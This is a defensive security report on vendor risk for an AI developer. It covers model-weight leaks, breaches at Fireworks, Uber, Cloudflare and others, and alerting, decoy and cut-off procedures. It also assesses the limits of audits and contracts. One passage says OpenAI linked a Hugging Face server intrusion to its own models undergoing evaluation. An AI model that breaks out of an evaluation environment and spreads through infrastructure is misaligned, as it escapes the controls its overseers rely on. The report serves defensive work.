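RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online after Meta had given them to approved researchers. In early 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in at a cloud provider, because people outside the developer already had copies, so encryption and outbound limits on the developer's own account would not have prevented either one.

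杨 and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, both report that the Fireworks breach affected model weights, which makes it a closer match to the danger described here. 杨 describes the weights as incomplete, which could mean fragments of a file or copies saved partway through training. A thief might be able to run a half-trained model but not a fragment. Many Fireworks customers start from models that anyone can download, so they may have mainly lost their own additional training. Fireworks has since moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection.

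A July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI field, shows how quickly an intruder can take over a host's control systems. Code hidden in an uploaded dataset ran on a machine that processed it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder then took over the underlying server, collected cloud credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found that the intruder had accessed internal datasets and credentials. It reported no theft of weights, and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. OpenAI (2026) linked the incident to its own models, which were undergoing an evaluation, but a criminal with similar tools could follow the same route.

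Criminals may also have less reason to steal weights than to steal access to a model. Greig reports that the groups behind LLMjacking mainly look for tokens and credentials, and a thief with a terabyte of weights would need expensive machines to run them. A group could still extort money from the developer by threatening to publish the weights, which would not require running them.

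## Noticing misuse and cutting a vendor off

Smaller datasets, narrower credentials and slower connections reduce what a thief can take. They help much more if somebody notices and stops the theft in progress. That is difficult when the thief uses a vendor's own credential, as Uber found in October 2026.

Uber's cloud security team was monitoring the storage area it had set up for Fireworks, but no alert went off when an intruder read the driver's licences there. According to *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*, Uber told Iowa's authorities in a notice that this was because the intruder used valid credentials and access paths that Uber had already approved for the vendor.

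The data stolen in the Uber breach was in Uber's own storage, so Uber was able to count every file that anyone read there, although *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) describes the data as stolen from a service provider.

Signs of a break-in, such as repeated wrong passwords, known malware or a login from a new country, trigger ordinary alerts. But a thief using a vendor's credential looks much like the vendor's own program, which may normally read thousands of files at 2 a.m. from a rented server. A useful alert therefore has to be based on what that vendor usually does.

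### Alerts that don't need a failed login

Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* recommends watching the volume, timing and location of a vendor's access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises raising an alert when someone downloads far more than they normally do.

Suppose a vendor reads about 2,000 of Fernhill's files a day, and Fernhill sets an alert at 6,000 files a day. A thief who copies 150,000 files in an hour sets it off in under three minutes. A thief who guesses the threshold can stay just below it by taking almost 4,000 extra files a day, but then needs more than five weeks to copy all 150,000. The vendor normally reads 60,000 files in 30 days, so Fernhill could also set an alert at 90,000 files in any 30 days. That alert would go off after about eight days, when the slower thief had copied about 30,000 files.

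If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. and the security team doesn't read it until 9, a thief who works quickly will already have finished. When someone uses a vendor's credential to read a very large amount of data, the system should suspend the credential automatically and let a person decide in the morning whether to restore it.

Volume alerts are less useful for a vendor that trains models, because a training job may legitimately read a whole dataset at once. But Fernhill starts those jobs itself, so it can raise an alert for any bulk read when no job is running. Uber has not published how much data Fireworks normally read or how quickly the intruder copied the licences, so it is unclear whether a volume alert would have caught the theft or whether the theft would have looked like another training job.

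### Decoy records and decoy credentials

A decoy record is an invented entry that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Support agents look up customers who write in, which an invented customer never does, so even one lookup of a decoy record is worth investigating.

Suppose Fernhill hides 100 decoy records among its 200,000 customer records and limits its support tool to 500 lookups a day. An attacker who takes 500 records a day at random has a 63% chance of opening a decoy within four days and a 98% chance within 16. With only 10 decoys, the chance within 16 days is 34%. Decoys cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to use only 10.

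Decoys don't work inside a dataset that the vendor reads in full, because every normal job would set off the alarm. Fernhill can instead put a decoy file in the same folder as the dataset and leave the decoy off the list of files that the job reads. A thief who copies the whole folder will take the decoy too.

A decoy credential grants no access and raises an alarm when someone tries it. Fernhill could put one among the settings it stores with a host and another in an old support ticket. The thieves who took data through Drift and through Fireworks both searched what they had stolen for credentials, and the thief at Cursor used some of them. If each vendor gets a different decoy, Fernhill can also tell from the alarm which vendor lost it. Decoys are especially valuable where the vendor holds the data, because Fernhill can't see the vendor's logs but will still get an alarm when someone tries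 the credential.

An attacker can sometimes recognize a decoy. The ID of an AWS key, for example, reveals which account issued it, so Fernhill should not create all its decoys in an account that it uses for nothing else. Fernhill also has to give its redaction software a list of the decoys, or the software will remove them. A thief who only wants driver's licences may never try a key.

### Keeping logs the vendor can't change

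Okta's customers depended on Okta's logs, and Okta's investigators overlooked the downloads for two weeks. A customer that owns the storage can keep its own record of downloads. After Fireworks' warning on October 9, Uber took until October 13 to determine that the intruder had read personal data, according to Sriram.

Notion's stolen data was in Fireworks' systems, so Notion had to rely on Fireworks to tell it what the thieves had taken. The first answer took six days, not much longer than Uber's four, but it covered only the test data. Notion did not learn until November 6 that the thieves might also have reached customers' data.

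Cloud storage services often don't record individual file reads unless the customer turns this on, partly because the records cost money to keep. Fernhill should turn it on for anything a vendor can read and send the records to a separate account that the vendor's credentials can't reach, since an intruder who can delete the logs probably will. Cloud Security Alliance's *Uber Cybersecurity Incident: Which Logs Do IR Teams Need to Focus On?* uses an earlier breach at Uber to show how audit logs let investigators reconstruct what an intruder did.

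Thirty days of logs is too little, and a year gives a more comfortable margin. In Notion's case, 31 days passed between Fireworks first finding someone misusing its credentials and Notion learning that customers' data might be involved.

### How long a customer waits for a warning

The table counts days from the first known misuse. Neither company has published that date for the Mixpanel breach, so that count starts when Mixpanel discovered the breach.

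| Case | First known misuse | Vendor discovers it | Customer gets notice | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, 2023 | September 28 | 18 days | 21 days | 19 days |
| Mixpanel with OpenAI, 2025 | Not published | November 9 | At most 16 days after discovery | At most 17 days after discovery |
| Fireworks with Uber, 2026 | October 7 | The day before | 2 days | 2 days |
| Fireworks with Notion, 2026 | October 6 or 24 | Same day | 27 or 9 days | 28 or 10 days |

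In these figures, discovery for Okta means the day its staff identified the compromised service account. Access ended when Okta disabled that account, although some stolen tokens worked for up to two more days. OpenAI gives the date it received the stolen dataset but not the date of Mixpanel's first warning, which came earlier. Notion has two figures because it isn't clear which of the two intrusions at Fireworks exposed its data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened.

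The Uber case is the fastest, and also the most frustrating, because a warning to every customer on the evening of October 6 might have prevented the theft. Fireworks may not have known then which customers were at risk, and a company with 10,000 customers will hesitate to alarm them all. But a false alarm on October 6 would have harmed a customer much less than waiting until October 9 for an accurate warning.

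A customer that waits for a vendor's notice will probably receive it after the attackers have finished copying data. According to 杨's report, Fireworks has seen no successful entry to its customer-facing systems since October 25, so Notion's disconnection on the morning of November 3 probably kept nobody out. Notion was still right to disconnect, because it couldn't know that the attackers had gone, and they could have come back.

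The notice may also understate the loss, as it did for Notion, so the customer should base its response on everything the vendor could reach, even if the vendor has confirmed the theft of only one file. The people whose data was exposed wait longest to be told. Uber began notifying drivers on November 10, 34 days after the intruder read their data and four weeks after Uber confirmed the access.

Some customers notice the misuse themselves, as most of the hijacked Okta customers did. Cursor says its own monitoring detected the unauthorized activity, though it doesn't say which alert fired or on what day.

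### Cutting a vendor off, step by step

Once Fernhill has good reason to think that attackers control a vendor, it should do five things in this order:

1. Disable every credential the vendor holds, at the service that issued it, and end any sessions that are already open.
2. Block the vendor's connections. This includes removing its scripts from web pages, stopping its software and sending it no more data.
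3. Rotate every other credential that the vendor could have seen, starting with the most powerful.
4. Search the logs for any use of all these credentials, going back to the earliest date when attackers could have had them.
5. Restore the connection with new credentials, after the vendor has explained what happened and someone at Fernhill has checked the repair.

The order of the steps matters most at the beginning. If Fernhill changed a database password while the vendor still had access to where Fernhill stores it, an intruder using that access could read the new one. Fernhill should also save the logs of any account or machine before deleting it, because the fourth step depends on them.

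Disabling a credential takes minutes if the inventory is accurate. Rotation can take weeks because it has to cover every credential the vendor could have seen. Besides the keys Fernhill deliberately gave the vendor, these include passwords in support tickets, tokens in training data, and the key that an engineer pasted into a shared chat to get a job working.

Cursor's experience shows why the most powerful credentials should be replaced first. Cursor says it noticed the intruder, deactivated the key it had given to Fireworks and started rotating credentials. It next lists the attack of October 29, in which the intruder used a stolen credential to plant the tampered Claude Code extension. If those events happened in the order listed, the intruder used that credential before Cursor's staff had replaced it. Cursor eventually replaced all the credentials in use across its internal systems, including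 those it had no evidence were exposed. It also sent affected customers lists of the specific keys to replace and asked the services that had issued them to revoke them, which protects customers who are slow to respond.

The search in the fourth step should also cover anything an intruder has added or changed, such as the new account with an ordinary-sounding name at BeyondTrust or the changed login connection at 1Password. Revoking the stolen session would not disable either one.

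Restoring a vendor's access too early wastes the work of detecting the misuse and cutting the vendor off. David notes that, as of mid-November, Fireworks had not said how attackers first got its internal credentials. Fireworks has replaced the affected credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and restricted its network paths, but customers can't judge whether those repairs fix the original cause without knowing what it was. A customer that reconnects anyway can at least give Fireworks less access than before.

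### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

After the Okta breach of October 2023, Cloudflare followed much of this procedure, mostly well. It replaced thousands of credentials but missed four, which an intruder used in November. Prince and colleagues, who describe the intrusion, attribute it to a nation-state.

The four credentials were an access token and three service accounts. The token belonged to Moveworks, a chatbot that answers employees' requests, and let its holder connect to Cloudflare's internal Atlassian server from outside. One account belonged to the planning tool Smartsheet and had administrator rights in the bug-tracking software. Another gave access to the source code system, and the third to an isolated AWS environment with no customer data. Two of the four therefore existed only to connect other vendors' products.

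Cloudflare's staff had skipped these credentials because they mistakenly believed nobody was using them. Even if they had been right, they should have revoked the credentials. Unused credentials should be the easiest to deal with, because revoking them breaks nothing.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 18 | The intruder from the Okta breach enters Cloudflare's Okta system |
| November 14 | An intruder starts probing Cloudflare's systems |
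| November 15 | The intruder enters the internal wiki and the bug tracker |
| November 16 | The intruder creates an Atlassian account that looks like an employee's |
| November 22 | The intruder installs remote-control software on the server and reaches the source code |
| November 23 | An alert goes off, and staff disable the Smartsheet account 35 minutes later |
| November 24 | Last known activity, and staff remove the remote-control software |

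The intruder viewed 202 wiki pages, 36 bug reports and 120 code repositories. Cloudflare couldn't establish whether 76 of those repositories had left its network, and treated all 76 as stolen. The intruder also tried and failed to reach a server connected to a São Paulo data center that was not yet in use. Cloudflare credits its access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys with keeping the intruder away from its global network and customers' data.

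Cloudflare's alert fired because the intruder added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators, not because a login failed. A request for a list of administrators had similarly exposed the intruder at 1Password. By the time Cloudflare's alert fired, the intruder had been inside the Atlassian server for eight days. An alert for any use of a credential that staff believed to be idle would have fired on the first day. If the credential really had been idle, no legitimate use would have set off a false alarm.

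Disabling the Smartsheet account didn't end the intrusion either, because the remote-control software no longer needed the account. The last activity came about 18 hours later. This is why blocking connections and searching for anything the intruder added are separate steps.

Cloudflare replaced all but four of several thousand credentials, but an attacker needs only the ones that still work, so the percentage replaced is a poor measure of the remaining danger. Because of the four omissions, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials and examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder.

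### Rehearsing a cut-off

Oversight Institute suggests that a company make sure it can revoke an important vendor's access within hours, and test this with one vendor. This is a sensible start, though a few hours is slow against an attacker who steals data with a script. It can still limit the damage from one who returns over several days, as Cloudflare's attacker did.

Fernhill could begin with a drill on its customer support tool, held on a quiet weekday. A week before the drill, a tester uses the tool's credential once from an unusual address to look up a few decoy records, without telling anyone. At 10 a.m. on the day of the drill, the tester announces that attackers control the vendor. The security team then carries out the five steps for real while the tester times each one.

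The tester judges the result by trying things, because a completed checklist would have hidden Cloudflare's mistake. Fernhill passes if:

- the service refuses every old credential within an hour, including refresh tokens and sessions that were open at 10 a.m.
- the team finds the tester's lookups from the week before and can list the records
- the rest of Fernhill's product keeps working, or fails only in ways the team predicted
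- the tool works again by the end of the day, with new credentials and no more access than it needs

Fernhill has failed if one old key still works, even when the team has replaced 50 others. The team should then find out why the list omitted that key, since the same gap probably affects other vendors.

The exercise might take four people a day. For a vendor that Fernhill can't safely disconnect, such as the inference provider, the team can practise first on a test copy of the service, though a test copy often lacks the forgotten connections that cause problems. Later rehearsals should happen on a weekend without warning, since Cl0p attacked MOVEit on a holiday weekend and Cloudflare's alert went off on Thanksgiving Day. More than one engineer should be able to carry out the procedure, in case one is unavailable.

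### What a cut-off costs

A company can cut off an analytics service with little disruption. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its website and later stopped using it altogether, and customers could still call OpenAI's models. Fireworks was harder to remove because its customers' products ran partly on its machines.

Notion stopped serving open-weight models through Fireworks and switched off Insights, the feature that showed customers how they used AI. Cursor moved all its model requests to other providers, took its extension marketplace offline and temporarily disabled services "well beyond what the evidence required", which interrupted some features. It then reviewed each internal service before turning it back on. Neither company has said how much money this cost.

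Both could move their traffic because other companies can run the same models. A developer that has put its own model on one provider's machines cannot do this unless it has prepared an alternative. Suppose Fernhill earns $50,000 a day from customers its inference provider serves. A two-day cut-off over a false alarm would cost it $100,000. If the theft of those customers' prompts would cost Fernhill $2 million, the cut-off is worth it when it has more than a 5% chance of preventing the theft. That threshold is easy to meet on the first day of an intrusion but much harder to meet three weeks later, when the attackers have probably copied everything already and the main reason to act is to stop them from coming back.

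Fernhill can reduce the disruption by cutting the provider off in stages. It can revoke the provider's key to the storage folder immediately, because the running servers have already loaded the weights and customers won't notice until a server restarts. Next, it can stop sending the provider customers' prompts, which will interrupt the service. Fernhill could keep enough of its own machines ready to serve its most important customers and ask the others to wait.

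A second outside provider would avoid the interruption, but it would need its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them from. Fernhill can keep that copy encrypted and release the key only when it needs the machines. Starting up might then take an hour, and Fernhill could time it in a rehearsal.

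## What questionnaires, certificates and contracts add

Like most companies, Fernhill probably starts with paperwork when it takes on a new vendor. Suppose it is buying a customer support tool. Someone in purchasing sends the vendor a questionnaire with 200 questions, asks for its latest audit report, and looks up its score with a firm that rates companies' security. A lawyer then adds security clauses to the contract.

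The paperwork can help Fernhill avoid a vendor that is likely to have a breach, or oblige the vendor to do things that Fernhill can't do itself. It doesn't reduce what an attacker inside the vendor could take.

### What a SOC 2 report attests

Many American companies ask technology vendors for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under the rules of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. Under ISO 27001, an international standard, a company receives a certificate for the way it manages its information security.

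SOC 2 has no list of required safeguards. Carbone's *SOC 2 Controls List* says the AICPA sets criteria that describe outcomes, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. (Carbone's company sells help with SOC 2.) The company also decides how often to carry out each control, and the auditor tests whether it kept to that schedule. A vendor that promises to review its accounts once a year, and does so, can pass, while one that promises monthly reviews and misses two has the missed reviews counted against it.

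A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. Blanco-Best's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement for a U.S. Department of Labor review, explains that in a Type 2 report the auditor gives an opinion on three statements by the vendor's management:

1. The description of the system matches the one the vendor designed and ran during the period.
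2. The controls in that description were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that the vendor would meet its commitments to customers.
3. Those controls worked effectively throughout the period.

The report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, which are often more useful than the opinion.

The auditor's opinion generally covers the systems behind a particular service, so a support desk or an engineer's side project may fall outside it. The vendor may also "carve out" the firms it relies on, so that the report describes their services but the auditor doesn't test their controls. Including those controls in the audit is uncommon, according to Strike Graph's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page from a seller of compliance software.

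Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* explains that a vendor's controls can depend on steps the vendor assumes its customers will take. A service like Snowflake in 2024 could list MFA as one of these steps, and a customer that never read the list would be exposed despite the vendor's clean audit report.

Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional. Carbone puts the deletion of confidential data at the end of its retention period under confidentiality, so a vendor can have a clean SOC 2 report even if the auditor never tested whether it deletes that data. The AICPA published proposed changes to the criteria for public comment on November 16, 2026, but auditors still use the 2017 version.

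Even a careful audit has limits. In a report published by Omada (2023), which sells software for managing logins, the auditor warns that people make mistakes and that someone can get around any system of controls.

### Certificates at companies that were breached

Okta was extensively certified before its 2023 breach. Okta's *ESG Fact Sheet* (2023) lists SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP Moderate, a US government approval for cloud services, for the period that ended eight months before the breach. Okta says it has had a SOC 2 audit every year since 2012. The attacker still got into its support system with the password of a service account that had no MFA. The listed certificates apply to Okta's main login product, and only the full audit report, which Okta restricts to customers, would show whether the auditors examined the support system.

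One breach at a certified vendor is weak evidence that certificates don't work, because so many vendors have them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 vendors have a certificate, and having one halves the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. In an average year, attackers would breach 45 vendors with a certificate and 10 without. Certified vendors would make up 82% of the victims even though the certificate halved their risk.

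To measure how SOC 2 reports affect breach rates, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without them. The nearest evidence is *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), which examined auditors' statements on financial controls under an American accounting law and couldn't use them to distinguish companies that had breaches from those that didn't. Those audits are about the accounts, so the result is only a weak reason to doubt SOC 2.

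LiteLLM's case raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone did the audit properly. When attackers put malicious code in its package in March 2026, the company's website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reports that the startup Delve had handled the certification work.

Days before the attack, an anonymous group of Delve's customers accused it of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the audited company had had no security incidents and had lost no customers, and the sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

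Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions when, according to DeepDelver, the customer had not yet described its system. This is harder to explain than shared wording, which could come from an innocent template. Delve denies the accusations, saying that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also offered customers free new audits.

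Nobody has shown that a weak audit led to the attack on LiteLLM. The attackers came in through a security scanner, and an honest auditor who sampled the company's procedures might well have missed that route. On March 30 LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certification through another compliance company, Vanta, and find independent auditors. LiteLLM's notice *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces the new report but is undated, so it is unclear whether the report came before the second attack in October.

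The AICPA has also found a wider problem with accounting firms that rely too heavily on compliance software and produce identical reports, sample sizes and tests for different clients, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). In May 2026 the AICPA told the reviewers who check accounting firms to look for this. Where the risk seems high, they may compare several of a firm's SOC 2 audits, often about five, from different partners.

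Fernhill can do some checking of its own. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises Delve's customers to confirm in writing that the auditors designed and ran their own tests, and to compare the report's conclusions with how their security actually works. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same confirmation, then spend perhaps an hour reading the parts of the report that matter for its own data: which systems the report covers, which companies the vendor carved out, which tests failed, and what the vendor expects customers to do. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, buyers more often feel reassured by receiving the report and move on.

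### Questionnaires

A questionnaire can ask about Fernhill's own concerns, which an audit report may not cover. Its weakness is that the vendor writes the answers.

In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small and medium-sized Danish software companies, people who fill in questionnaires complained that the questions were inconsistent, irrelevant and complicated. They also said that the work revealed gaps in their own systems and could stand in for a certificate they didn't have. One participant said the resulting tasks often lost attention once the questionnaire was finished. The study collected opinions and didn't measure breaches.

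DeepDelver describes how the writer's company gave a customer false answers to a security questionnaire. The company let Delve's software answer about 70% of the questions from its standard policies. Some answers described security tests that had never taken place, and the company kept quiet to win the sale. But some customers asked to see the report of a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired testers) or the latest risk assessment. The company couldn't produce honest ones, and it lost several deals while those reviews dragged on.

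This is one anonymous account, but it suggests Fernhill would learn more from ten requests for documents than from 200 yes-or-no questions. For the support tool, Fernhill could ask the vendor to list every account that can open customers' attachments and whether each has MFA. The vendor might notice a service account like Okta's while compiling the list.

### Security scores

Companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard examine a vendor from the outside. As *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) explains, they collect public signs such as services exposed to the internet, run many checks on them and combine the results into a score. Purchasing departments and insurers use these scores.

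There is better evidence for scores than for questionnaires or certificates, though much of it comes from sellers or depends on their data.

| Study | Finding | Link to a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues, 2019 | Outside measurements of nearly 37,000 organizations correlate with infections by botnets | One researcher worked at BitSight, which supplied the data |
| Choi and Johnson's hospital study | Hospitals with low ratings were more likely to have a breach | University researchers using BitSight's ratings |
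| SecurityScorecard's own figures | Companies rated B were 2.9 times as likely to have a breach as those rated A | The seller's own claim |

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) studied botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. An infection is a sign of poor security, but it isn't a theft of customers' data. The hospital study is closer to what Fernhill needs. It covered 594 hospitals, according to Healthcare IT News' *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings*. Burton, writing for BitSight in *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*, reports that the link held for scores of 400 or lower. BitSight's scale runs from 250 to 900, so this evidence supports avoiding the worst vendors but helps little in choosing between two decent ones.

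HIPAA Journal reports that B-rated vendors are 2.9 times as likely to be breached as A-rated ones, which would matter a great deal if it were right. Suppose Fernhill has 40 vendors, and an A-rated vendor has a 1% chance of a breach each year. The chance of at least one breach in a year would be 69% if all 40 were B-rated and 33% if all were A-rated. Screening would roughly halve the risk, but Fernhill should still expect a breach every few years.

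Scores work least well for some of the vendors an AI developer should worry about. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, point out that scans often lack data on small and medium-sized companies because nobody has a complete record of which internet addresses belong to them. They propose examining the technology on a company's website instead and report accurate predictions. Karir works for a risk-analytics company, so others should repeat the test.

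A scan also can't examine a company's internal systems. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) acknowledges that outside ratings miss many aspects of internal security. No scan would have found Okta's password in an employee's Google account or the tokens on Drift's servers. A scan could have found the internet-facing MOVEit portals, but their flaw wasn't publicly known until Cl0p exploited it. Scans are more useful in the days after a warning, when they can show which vendors still have an exposed system to patch.

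### What a contract can and cannot do

A customer can do little once a vendor has failed, as the FBI learned in September 2026, when the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into the bureau's job site. *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026) reports that the stolen data included employees' psychiatric records and the street addresses of human intelligence operatives.

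Their sources said the software was PeopleSoft, Oracle's system for managing staff, and that Accenture was responsible for the platform. In June, Google had warned of attacks on PeopleSoft, and Oracle had issued fixes the same day. The FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, said that a contractor had failed to install a security patch for the platform. The FBI removed that contractor on October 5. Accenture said it would continue to work for the bureau.

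Removing someone may prevent the next mistake, but it can't recover the addresses. A clause requiring urgent patches within, say, seven days could have helped here because a patch existed, but only if someone at the FBI had checked that it was installed. The same clause would have been useless against the MOVEit flaw, which was unknown at the time. When a serious warning appears, a customer can ask for proof that the patch was installed, or test the site itself if the contract permits. The FBI has not published its contract terms with Accenture.

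A contract can require a vendor to report a breach before it is sure of every detail, and to delete data that it might otherwise keep indefinitely. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) recommends writing security practices into vendor contracts, along with enforcing MFA and removing inactive accounts. A contract can also let the customer leave early, which gives the vendor a reason to take the customer's complaints seriously.

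Audit rights are often narrower than they sound. For example, Okta's security terms (2023) promised customers a yearly SOC 2 audit and a copy of the report on request, which is much less than a right to inspect the support system.

Compensation is usually limited too, because vendors commonly cap what they will pay at about a year's fees. Fernhill pays $60,000 a year for its support tool, so if a theft of the customer database cost it $2 million, it might recover 3%. It would recover nothing from the developers of its model gateway, which tops its exposure ranking, because it uses the program free under a licence that disclaims liability.

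### What regulators require

Financial firms have less choice about vendor paperwork than Fernhill does. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to continuously monitor the risk from their technology suppliers and to include specific terms in their contracts with those suppliers.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Main demands concerning vendors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | A register of technology contracts, set contract terms, and exit plans for important services | Has applied since January 17, 2025 |
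| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | Firms that the state's Department of Financial Services licenses | A written policy on vendors' security, and notice to the regulator within 72 hours of establishing that an incident has occurred, including at a vendor | Dates from 2017, and the last of the 2023 amendments took effect on November 1, 2025 |
| NIST's supply-chain guidance | Nobody in the private sector, unless a contract or another rule requires it | Assessing suppliers and passing requirements on to their own suppliers | NIST issued a full revision in May 2022 |

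None of these binds a company simply because it develops AI. They reach AI developers mostly through customers, since a bank that buys access to a model has to put DORA's terms into the contract. The EU's financial supervisors can also oversee a technology supplier directly if they designate it as critical, and in November 2025 they named the first group, which included the largest cloud providers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, but it doesn't prescribe clauses for their vendor contracts.

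Fernhill can benefit from DORA without being subject to it. A cloud provider that already gives banks audit rights and help with leaving has contract wording for both, so Fernhill can ask for the same terms.

### Clauses worth insisting on

The most useful clauses make a technical restriction possible or keep it working.

| Clause | What it lets Fernhill do |
|---|---|
| The vendor sends its requests from listed addresses and gives 30 days' warning of changes | Use a network allowlist without breaking the connection |
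| The vendor keeps a year of logs on access to Fernhill's data and supplies them within 24 hours | Look for misuse in systems it can't monitor |
| The vendor telephones within 24 hours of suspecting an intrusion | Cut off access while the attackers may still be copying data |
| The vendor deletes data by a fixed date, including copies at its own vendors, and lets Fernhill test this | Enforce a limit on how long data stays |
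| Fernhill may suspend the vendor's access at any time, including for a drill | Disable a credential automatically without breaking the contract |

A vendor can spend weeks deciding whether it has had a breach, so the 24 hours in the notice clause should start when the vendor has reason to suspect that someone has misused a credential or system that could reach Fernhill's data. If they start only when the vendor confirms that attackers took the data, the clause adds little. The earlier start will produce some false alarms. The clause should also cover intrusions at the vendor's own vendors and require a phone call to a number that someone answers at night, since at BORN Ontario an email filter caught the warning about MOVEit.

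A large cloud provider may refuse to change its standard contract for a customer of Fernhill's size, but a smaller vendor may be more willing if Fernhill offers to drop the 200-question form in return.
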